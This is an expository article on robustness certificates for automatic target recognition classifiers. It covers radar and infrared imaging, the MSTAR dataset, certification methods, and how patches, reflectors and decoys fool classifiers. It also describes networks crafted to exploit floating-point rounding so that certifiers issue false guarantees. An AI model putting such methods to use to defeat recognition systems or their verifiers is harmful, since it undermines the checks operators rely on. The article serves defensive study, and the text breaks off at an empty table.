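# What local robustness certificates mean for automatic target recognition classifiers

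## Target recognition classifiers and the ways they are fooled

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects or names military objects in sensor data, such as tanks in a radar image or trucks in a thermal image. Engineers have worked on it for about five decades, and neural networks have done most of the naming since the 2010s. A small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a network give the wrong name, and an opponent who wants to hide vehicles has reason to look for such changes. One response from computer science is the local robustness certificate, a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given image. How useful such a proof is against an army with paint, metal reflectors and inflatable tanks depends on what the numbers in an image represent and which of them the opponent can change.

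### From scene to report

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design for radar to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A prescreener quickly scans a large scene and discards obvious background. A discrimination stage then examines the remaining regions more closely and rejects natural clutter such as rocks and trees. Finally, the classifier identifies what is left. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a test package from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross write that a full radar scene may cover a square kilometer or more, while a target chip, the small image cut out around one candidate object, covers perhaps a few hundred square meters. The chip may not contain a target.

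The output is a report. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the report normally gives the object's position in the image and on the map, the categories assigned to the object and a probability estimate for each category. In most systems a person reads the report and decides what to do.

A certificate for a classifier assumes that the prescreener has already produced a chip. If the prescreener misses a vehicle, the classifier receives no chip of it, so there is no answer to certify.

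Target recognition terms vary in meaning. Zhou and colleagues note that "detection" once meant prescreening alone and later came to include discrimination as well. The US Army has separate levels for human observers, which Self, Miller and Dixon (2005) revised in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For Human Targets, Urban Operations*. Detection means that something in view may be of military interest, enough to make the observer look closer. Classification gives its class, such as tracked or wheeled. Recognition gives the category within the class, such as tank or personnel carrier, and identification gives the model, such as M1A2 or T-80. Ratches (2011) adds another level, fingerprinting, which picks out one particular vehicle, in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology*.

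In machine learning, "classify" has a looser meaning: to choose one label from a fixed list, however coarse or fine the labels are. A network that tells a T-62 from a T-72 is therefore a classifier, though the Army calls that task identification.

None of these levels establishes which side a vehicle belongs to. Under the Army's 1992 definitions, identification determined allegiance. The 2005 revision dropped this and stated that no level confirms allegiance, which is surely right, since armies on both sides of a war may drive the T-72. Misidentification means that the system declares an object to be something other than what is actually on the ground. It is therefore a narrower failure than mistaking friend for foe.

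### What a pixel means in radar, infrared and visible images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates a scene with pulses sent from an aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. The range, or straight-line distance to whatever reflected a pulse, is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, as ICEYE's *A Simple Form of Radar Imaging* explains. An echo that returns after 100 microseconds has come from 15 kilometers away.

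Range gives only one dimension of an image. A small antenna has a broad beam, so it cannot separate two objects side by side at the same distance. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) solves this by collecting echoes from many positions along its flight path, which a computer combines as if one very long antenna had received them. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, use back-projection to do this. For each point on the ground, the method calculates how the phase of an echo from that point (its position within the wave cycle) should shift as the aircraft moves, undoes the shift and adds up the echoes. Energy from that point is reinforced, while energy from elsewhere largely cancels.

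Each pixel is then a complex number with a phase and a magnitude, which measures the strength of the echo. Most classifiers receive only the magnitude. Goodwin and colleagues convert it to decibels, 20 log₁₀ of the magnitude, then shift and rescale the result so that most values lie between −1 and 1. Equal steps in pixel value then represent equal ratios of echo strength, and a step of 20 decibels is a tenfold change in magnitude. Other pipelines go further. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) stretches the contrast of every chip between its own 1st and 99th percentiles, so the same pixel value can represent different echo strengths in different chips.

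Radar images look little like photographs. NASA explains that calm water and other smooth surfaces appear black because they reflect the pulse away from the radar, while rough surfaces scatter some of it back and look brighter. On a vehicle, the strongest returns come from corners and flat plates. These structures, called scatterers, appear as bright points or lines, often with a dark shadow behind the vehicle where the pulse did not reach. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a small change in viewing angle may alter which scatterers dominate. A tank that has turned on the spot can therefore produce a noticeably different image.

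A thermal infrared camera focuses the radiation that surfaces emit onto an array of detectors, without sending out any signal of its own. A pixel's value rises with the radiation received in the camera's band, which depends on both the surface's temperature and its emissivity, or how readily it radiates at a given temperature. Bare metal emits poorly and reflects the cold sky, so it can look colder than painted metal at the same temperature. Converting a pixel value to degrees therefore requires a calibrated camera and knowledge of the surface. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a common difficulty in which a few parts of a vehicle are much hotter than the ground but most of the vehicle blends into it.

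Visible-light cameras work in the same way with reflected light. Each pixel usually holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, often from 0 to 255. These numbers depend on both the paint and the light falling on it, so the same olive hull gives different numbers at noon and at dusk. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares sensors and lists visible cameras as the only type that cannot work at night. SAR works day and night and has the longest range, but its pulses reveal the sensor's presence.

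When pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, the same change of 0.1 in a classifier's input may represent a multiplication of echo strength, a difference of a few degrees in surface temperature, or a slightly lighter green.

### MSTAR, the standard radar test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of SAR ATR studies still rely on one dataset from the 1990s, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it. An airborne radar imaged the vehicles at one-foot resolution near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. The public release has 17,096 target chips, of which 2,539 show SLICY, a test object made of simple geometric shapes. The other 14,557 show ten vehicles: the T-62 and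 T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal) and must identify vehicles imaged at 15°. Shaya uses 3,671 image chips for training and 3,203 for testing, while *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,747 and 2,425. The first set is larger because it includes three individual BMP-2s and three individual T-72s, while the second includes one of each. In each of the other eight classes, every training and test chip shows the same physical vehicle, so a high score there shows that a network can recognize that particular vehicle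 from an angle two degrees lower, but is weak evidence that it can recognize another vehicle of the same type.

Scores on this test are now about 99%, but there are good reasons not to expect the same accuracy in operations. Liu and colleagues point out that most of the public images come from the same grassy site, with the vehicle centered. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a spurious correlation between the background clutter and the class of the vehicle, which networks learn because it lowers their training error. Shaya measured how much information the clutter holds by setting the central 96×96 pixels of every 128×128 chip to zero in both training and testing, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10%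 for guessing.

That alone does not prove that a network given the whole chip relies on the grass, since the vehicle alone gave 98.5%. Shaya's other experiment comes closer to proving it. It used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset from Liu and colleagues with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on new chips from those scenes and 22.8% on chips from three cluttered ones. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network but was clearly not the only problem.

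The two-degree difference in viewing angle is also an easy test. With the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy on ATRNet-STAR when the nearest training angle was 15° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

MSTAR has a plainer gap for the study of deception. Wise and colleagues list the variations among its vehicles: turned turrets, open hatches, added fuel barrels, reactive armor, and different versions of the T-72. The list doesn't include camouflage nets or decoys, so a researcher who wants either in an MSTAR chip has to simulate it. Work on the other two sensors uses separate collections, including a database of visible and mid-wave infrared images from the Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate, which the military sensing center SENSIAC released publicly in 2008.

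### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. Goodwin and colleagues write the usual definition in symbols. Let *x* be an image that the classifier *f* labels correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a change *r* that is smaller than some limit ε (‖*r*‖ < ε) but results in a different label (*f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*)).

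Finding an adversarial example is often easy for anyone who has the network. The attacker uses the same kind of calculation as training, but keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to increase the error instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. The quickest version, the fast gradient sign method, computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. Slower methods take many steps and look for the smallest change that fools the network.

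The bars in ‖*r*‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Goodwin and colleagues don't specify which norm, though the choice matters a good deal. Most work on certificates uses either the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single pixel change.

An image has three pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. Changing them to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.90 gives pixel changes of 0.03, −0.04 and 0, with an ℓ2 norm of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. Brightening all three original pixels by 0.03 instead gives an ℓ2 norm of √(3 × 0.03²), or about 0.052, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03. The uniform brightening is therefore the larger change in the ℓ2 norm but the smaller one in the ℓ∞ norm.

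The two measures differ much more on a real chip. Brightening all 16,384 pixels of a 128×128 image by 0.03 gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.03 × 128 = 3.84. Turning one black pixel white gives a change with a norm of 1 by either measure. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 therefore allows the uniform brightening but not the single white pixel. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows the white pixel, but allows uniform brightening only up to about 0.008 per pixel. In general, for an image of *n* pixels, the ℓ2 norm of a change is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √*n* times as large.

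### Five things an opponent may do

Both norms describe changes to an image, and an opponent in the field seldom has the image. The SAR system forms it internally, Ye and colleagues observe, and breaking in to edit it is hard, whereas fixing objects to one's own vehicle is comparatively practical. Goodwin and colleagues had a related worry and computed their perturbations on the received radar signal, before image formation, instead of on the finished pixels. A change to the object or the scene, made to cause a wrong answer, is a physical attack. Counting digital tampering, the opponent has five options:

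- Alter pixels digitally: the opponent gets into the data between the sensor and the classifier and rewrites the values directly.
- Add reflectors: the opponent fixes metal shapes on or near the vehicle, which put extra bright points into the radar image.
- Apply an adversarial patch: the opponent attaches a confined printed, painted or thermal pattern that an optimization program has tuned to cause a wrong answer.
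- Camouflage the object: the opponent changes the appearance of the vehicle as a whole, with paint, nets or covers, so that it blends into its surroundings or loses its distinguishing features.
- Build a decoy: the opponent makes an object for the sensor's owner to take for a target of another kind, such as an inflatable tank.

An opponent can set pixels one by one only by tampering with the digital image. Any other attack has to pass through the sensor, and one piece of metal or one net changes many pixels together, by amounts that depend on the viewing angle, the weather or the light.

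Decoys also differ from the rest in what the correct label is. A T-72 with reflectors, a patch or a net on it is still a T-72, so a classifier that keeps labeling it as one is right. A classifier that labels an inflatable T-72 as a real one is wrong, even if no small change to the image would alter that label.

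## What a local robustness certificate proves

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a classifier *F* as ε-locally robust at an input *x*, for a chosen norm, if every image *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε satisfies *F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*). A certificate proves this for one *x* and one ε. The largest ε for which a method completes the proof is the image's certified radius.

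### One input, one set, the same answer

The input *x* is a single image with every pixel value fixed. A proof for a chip of a T-72 seen from the front does not apply to a chip of the same tank seen from the side. It does not even apply to a chip from the aircraft's next pass, unless that chip lies within ε of the first.

The perturbation set around *x* contains every image within ε of *x*, which is too many to test exhaustively. For a 128×128 chip with 256 gray levels and an ℓ∞ limit of one gray level, each of the 16,384 pixels can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same. That allows up to 3¹⁶³⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 7,800 digits. An attack program searches the set efficiently, but its failure shows only that this program did not find an image that changes the classifier's output. A proof covers every image in the set, so it holds against any attack that stays within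 ε, including attacks not yet invented, but it does not apply to larger perturbations.

A local robustness certificate proves that the classifier gives every image in a set the same label. It doesn't prove that the label is correct, because the definition doesn't include the true label. A certificate can therefore hold around a decoy that the classifier mislabels. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, uses a stricter definition in which every image in the set must receive the true label. Engineers can apply that definition to a labeled test set, but not to a new image from the field, because they don't yet know its true label.

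### Why "not proved" differs from "not robust"

A certifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a value of ε and returns either "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if the network is locally robust whenever it returns "verified". It is complete if an adversarial example exists whenever it returns "not verified".

A certifier must be sound, because otherwise its output proves nothing. Completeness is useful but not required, and most certifiers lack it. When an incomplete certifier returns "not verified", either the perturbation set contains an adversarial example or the method was too imprecise to rule one out, and the output does not distinguish the two cases.

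The undecided group can be small or large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (the MNIST benchmark) at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Their attacks changed the label of another 2.54%, which left fewer than 2% undecided. The undecided share was much larger on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier work at a radius of 0.141. The attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% of the test images, and 20.5% were left undecided. Those undecided images may be robust even though they were not verified.

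Completeness takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-complete for networks built from the usual ReLU neurons, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The survey by Li and colleagues also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certifying even a fixed fraction of the true radius. A practical certifier therefore has to be incomplete or leave some runs unfinished.

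### Bounding the margin layer by layer

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of that class minus the score of a rival. If the smallest margin over the whole perturbation set is above zero for every rival, no perturbation in the set can change the answer. Certification means finding that minimum, or a proven lower bound on it.

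A network with two pixels and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let h₁ be the score for class A and h₂ the score for class B. At the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so the network returns class A with a margin h₁ − h₂ of 0.4.

Now let each pixel change by up to ε = 0.1. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the range of values that the network can take. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for each quantity:

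- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
- x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.4 and 0, so h₂ is always 0.
- The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

That is a complete proof that the label is constant at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.18 the same steps fail:

- x₁ lies between 0.42 and 0.78, and x₂ between 0.02 and 0.38.
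- h₁ lies between 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04 and 0.76.
- h₂ lies between 0 and 0.78 + 0.38 − 1 = 0.16.
- The margin is at least 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12.

A lower limit of −0.12 does not rule out a change of label, so the method returns "not verified", even though the label never changes in the set. The first score falls to 0.04 only at (0.42, 0.38), and the second rises to 0.16 only at (0.78, 0.38). No image can produce both scores, because x₁ would need two different values, but interval propagation does not track that both scores depend on the same pixel. The true minimum margin is 0.04, at (0.42, 0.38), where h₂ is zero.

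The same rule applies to every layer of a full network. To find a neuron's lower limit, the program multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's lower limits and negative weights by its upper limits, then adds the products and the neuron's constant term. According to Li and colleagues, this takes four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much computation as running the network. However, the limits get looser with depth, and on an ordinary network the final ones are usually too loose to prove anything. Interval bounds work much better on networks trained with a penalty for loose intervals, which is called certified training.

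### Closing the gap with straight lines and case splits

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by a linear function of its inputs instead of by a fixed number, so it preserves some of the relationship between neurons' values that fixed bounds lose.

At ε = 0.18, the quantity inside h₁ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly. The quantity inside h₂ runs from −0.56 to 0.16, and over that range the bent graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two endpoints. That line has slope 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.56) = 2/9, which gives

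h₂ ≤ (2/9)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.44).

The margin is then at least x₁ − x₂ − (2/9)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.44). This expression is smallest at (0.42, 0.38), where it equals 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. The bound is now half as far from the true value of 0.04, but it is still negative.

The survey describes a "convex barrier" for methods that relax one neuron at a time. These methods cannot do better than solving the whole relaxed problem exactly by linear programming, and even that exact solution usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete method does.

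Branch-and-bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. The bend in h₂ caused the trouble, so the program treats its two sides separately:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.04.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 1, then the margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

Every image in the set falls into one of the two cases and both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. Instead of splitting neurons, a program can split the set of images. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this for α,β-CROWN, a leading certifier. The program computes a straight-line lower bound over a box of inputs. If the bound is inconclusive, it divides the box and computes bounds for the smaller boxes, processing tens of thousands in parallel on one graphics processor. In the small example,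 a single cut at x₁ = 0.6 is enough to complete the proof, even with plain intervals. The margin is at least 0.04 in the left half and at least 0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06 in the right half.

The three methods certify different radii for the same network and image:

| Method | Proven margin at ε = 0.1 | Proven margin at ε = 0.18 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.150 |
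| Linear relaxation | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.167 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.200 |

At ε = 0.2 the two scores tie at (0.4, 0.4), so the last row is the true limit. The other two rows are also correct, but they understate the network's robustness. A certified radius depends on the method and the computing time as well as on the network, so a small radius is weak evidence that the classifier is fragile.

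Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a tutorial on another certifier, describes case-splitting as a tree search. The program looks for an image in the set that receives a different label, and splits a neuron into two cases whenever it can neither find such an image nor rule one out. It has a proof only when every branch ends in a contradiction. The tree can grow exponentially with the size of the network, though good rules for choosing splits often keep it manageable.

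*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools still combine linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. One set of test problems used six image classifiers, all produced by certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 images overall and on 14% for the worst network. Each timeout lowers the network's score, whether or not the image was robust.

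### Lipschitz certificates

Bound propagation has to be rerun for every image, while a Lipschitz certificate does most of the computation once per network. The Lipschitz constant *L* of the margin is the most the margin can change per unit change in the input, measured here in the ℓ2 norm. If the margin at *x* is *m*, then the margin anywhere within ε of *x* is at least *m* − *L*ε. The predicted class therefore stays the same whenever *m* > *L*ε, and the certified radius is *m*/*L*.

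Tobler and colleagues derive an upper limit on *L* from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, and adding a constant, such as the −1 in h₂, doesn't change the distance between them, so both can be ignored. The whole network can therefore stretch a change in its input by at most the product of its layers' operator norms. For the last layer, only the difference between the two competing classes' scores matters, so the calculation uses the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their rows of weights.

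In the small example, the first layer has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and an operator norm of √2. The margin h₁ − h₂ has weights (1, −1), whose norm is also √2. The product is *L* = 2, so the margin of 0.4 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.4/2 = 0.2. The nearest change of label is actually 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283 away. The product is too large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the change as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In a deep network, this overestimate multiplies from layer to layer. Murray suspects that a loose constant explains the many undecided CIFAR-10 images.

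In return, the method certifies images quickly once it has been set up. Tobler and colleagues needed 17 minutes to compute tight constants for their digit classifier and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 classifier. After that, certifying each image took about 8 milliseconds, regardless of network size.

### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, randomized smoothing doesn't need the network's weights. It only needs to run the network many times, so it works on networks of any design and size. It builds a new classifier *g* from an existing one, *f*. To label an image, *g* runs *f* on many noisy copies of it, each made by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the label that *f* gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an image can be altered before *g*'s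 label can change.

Suppose *f* labels noisy copies of *x* as class A with probability at least pA, and as any other class with probability at most pB. If an opponent adds a change δ to the image, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ but keeps its shape. Class A's share of the copies may fall, and the proof gives the largest possible fall.

The proof assumes nothing about *f* except those two probabilities, so it must cover the worst classifier that fits them. The new cloud is denser than the old one in the direction of δ and thinner in the opposite direction, and the ratio of their densities changes steadily along that line. Class A therefore loses the most probability if *f* returns A only on the side facing away from δ, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

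Only the position along δ now matters, and it follows an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. Write Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For class A to have a share of pA before the shift, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) along the line from *x*. The shift moves the cloud's center ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, or beyond it, and the share falls to

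Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A rival class gains most if its region lies at the far end in the direction of δ. By the same reasoning, its share rises from pB to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A still wins as long as its worst share exceeds the rival's best one. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets: Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified ℓ2 radius

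R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the largest radius that can be certified from the two probabilities alone. For any larger change to the input, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same probabilities whose majority label changes.

Take σ = 0.5 and a chip for which 90% of noisy copies come out as "T-72" and 5% as "BMP-2", the most common rival. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.73. In practice the radius is a little smaller, because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

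1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Compute a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, set pB to 1 − pA and return the radius, which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

For the chip above, treating all the other labels as a single class with a 10% share lowers the certified radius to 0.64, and allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 0.63. On a 128×128 chip, the noise moves a typical copy about 0.5 × 128 = 64 units away in the ℓ2 norm, roughly a hundred times the certified radius.

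Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for pA is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying a much larger radius takes many more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the images harder to recognize.

The confidence level means that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Over the 3,203 chips in the larger MSTAR test set, that allows for about three false certificates on average. A sound calculation by bound propagation carries no such chance of error. The smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote *g*, not to the underlying network *f*, so a system that runs *f* once per image to save time has no certificate.

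### Certified accuracy and checks on images in use

Each certificate covers one image, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the classifier labeled 67% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1, its certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

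Mangal and colleagues prove that if an opponent changes every image by up to ε, in any way, the classifier's expected accuracy is still at least its certified accuracy at ε. This is because every image that was certified and correctly classified stays correctly classified, even if all the others are misclassified. Testing the classifier against particular attacks gives an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because the best possible attack could lower accuracy further.

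The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, no change within ε may alter what the image truly shows, which is a reasonable assumption for small ε. Second, the images the classifier sees in use must come from the same population as the test images. MSTAR meets the second condition poorly because it covers one grassy site and, for most classes, only one individual vehicle.

Certified accuracy is measured before anyone uses the classifier, so it does not identify which images in the field are safe to rely on. Mangal and colleagues describe a check for this at the time of use. The system runs the certifier on each incoming image, returns the label if the image passes and abstains if it fails. The perturbation set is now centered on the received image, which an opponent may already have altered. The check still works because distance is the same in both directions. If the opponent moved the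 original image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the received image, and a certificate around the received image covers it. The alteration therefore did not change the classifier's label.

The check establishes that the label is stable around the received image, but not that the opponent kept to the limit. An image altered well beyond the limit will still pass if it lies in the middle of a region where the classifier confidently returns the wrong label.

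A failed check carries no guarantee either, and an opponent can exploit it. Mangal and colleagues note in a footnote that someone who cannot force a wrong answer may still force the system to abstain, which makes the system less useful. Smoothing has the same weakness, because an opponent can make the classifier abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change inside the certified radius. An abstention may be enough for someone who wants to hide a tank, depending on what happens to the images the system rejects.

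Checks run during deployment also have to be fast. Certifying one ImageNet photograph by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. A majority vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it returns a label without a radius, and it abstained on 12% of images. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz certificates the best suited to deployment, and they argue that certification is worthwhile mainly for networks trained with it in mind. They are not neutral, because their own results are in Lipschitz methods, but the running times support their view.

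### Errors in the certifiers themselves

A program produces the certificate, and a proof that a method is sound does not show that the program implements it correctly. Tobler and colleagues wrote their Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code meets its specification. In the process, they found three flaws in an earlier certifier that Leino and colleagues released with a 2021 paper on training robust networks.

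The most damaging flaw was in the calculation of operator norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to a length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights were small enough, the length was less than a billionth, so the program underestimated the norm and hence the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network still computes essentially the same function. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

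Another flaw was that the program, which was supposed to leave only the winning class out of its list of rivals, left out every class whose score equaled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the program certified the answer at any radius. An image with equal scores lies exactly on the boundary between classes, where the slightest change can alter the label, and anyone with a copy of the network can search for one. The remaining flaw was numerical rounding, which turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights into zero, so every answer appeared infinitely robust.

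Apart from these bugs, the design had a weakness in how it estimated operator norms. It used power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate, whereas a sound certificate needs an upper bound. The verified program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For the first layer of the small example, whose norm is √2 ≈ 1.41, Gram iteration starts at 2.00 and gives 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two.

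On networks trained without tampering, the corrections made little difference. The verified certifier certified 95.74% of the digit images and the old one 95.76%. The large errors appeared when someone had prepared the network or the image to produce them.

As its creators acknowledged, the verified program's proof treats the network's calculations as exact, although real computers round numbers. Murray, one of the three, later looked for false certificates caused by this rounding. On ordinary networks, Murray found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none. Murray then altered a digit classifier by adding a constant of one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and canceling it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the huge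 intermediate values loses the small differences that decide the label. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that received a different label. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network yielded 370 false certificates.

Murray's remedy is to subtract a proven limit on the rounding error from the margin before checking it. This rejected every known false certificate and had little downside on five of six networks, but the share of CIFAR-10 images certified fell by 27 percentage points. Measuring the rounding error more precisely before deployment recovers much of that loss.

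Other certifiers have the same problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their output accordingly. All the certifiers they tested were vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could plant such a network, which matters to a military that buys classifiers from outside. An opponent with only paint and scrap metal could not.

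Certifiers also still contain programming errors. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the certifier NeuralSAT and 58 from the certifier nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. These counts may be too low, because the organizers usually do not know the right answers in advance and can detect a false "verified" only if another tool finds an image that disproves it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this difficulty by constructing test problems with known answers. They found a programming bug and several numerical tolerance issues in popular certifiers.

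A more lasting solution would be for certifiers to write out full proofs that a much smaller, simpler program could check. Marabou already has an option to do this, and the competition's organizers hope eventually to require it. *TorchLean* (2026) checks bound-propagation certificates in Lean, a general-purpose proof checker, though rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN's search and optimization in Lean was still unfinished in February 2026.

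## How large certified radii are in sensor units

Even an error-free certificate covers only the images within its radius, so its value against a real change to a vehicle depends on how many decibels, degrees or shades of paint that radius equals. The best published figures come from benchmarks of ordinary photographs, and most of the radii are small.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

Researchers usually give ℓ∞ radii in multiples of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks. They first train a teacher network on adversarial examples. The teacher resists attacks well, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each.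 They then train a second network, with the same seven-layer design, to give attacked images the same outputs that the teacher gives the clean versions. A penalty for loose interval bounds keeps the second network easy to certify.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best ℓ2 results among methods whose proofs hold with certainty. Its networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, so one run of the network gives both the label and the certified radius.

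| Norm and radius | Test images | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
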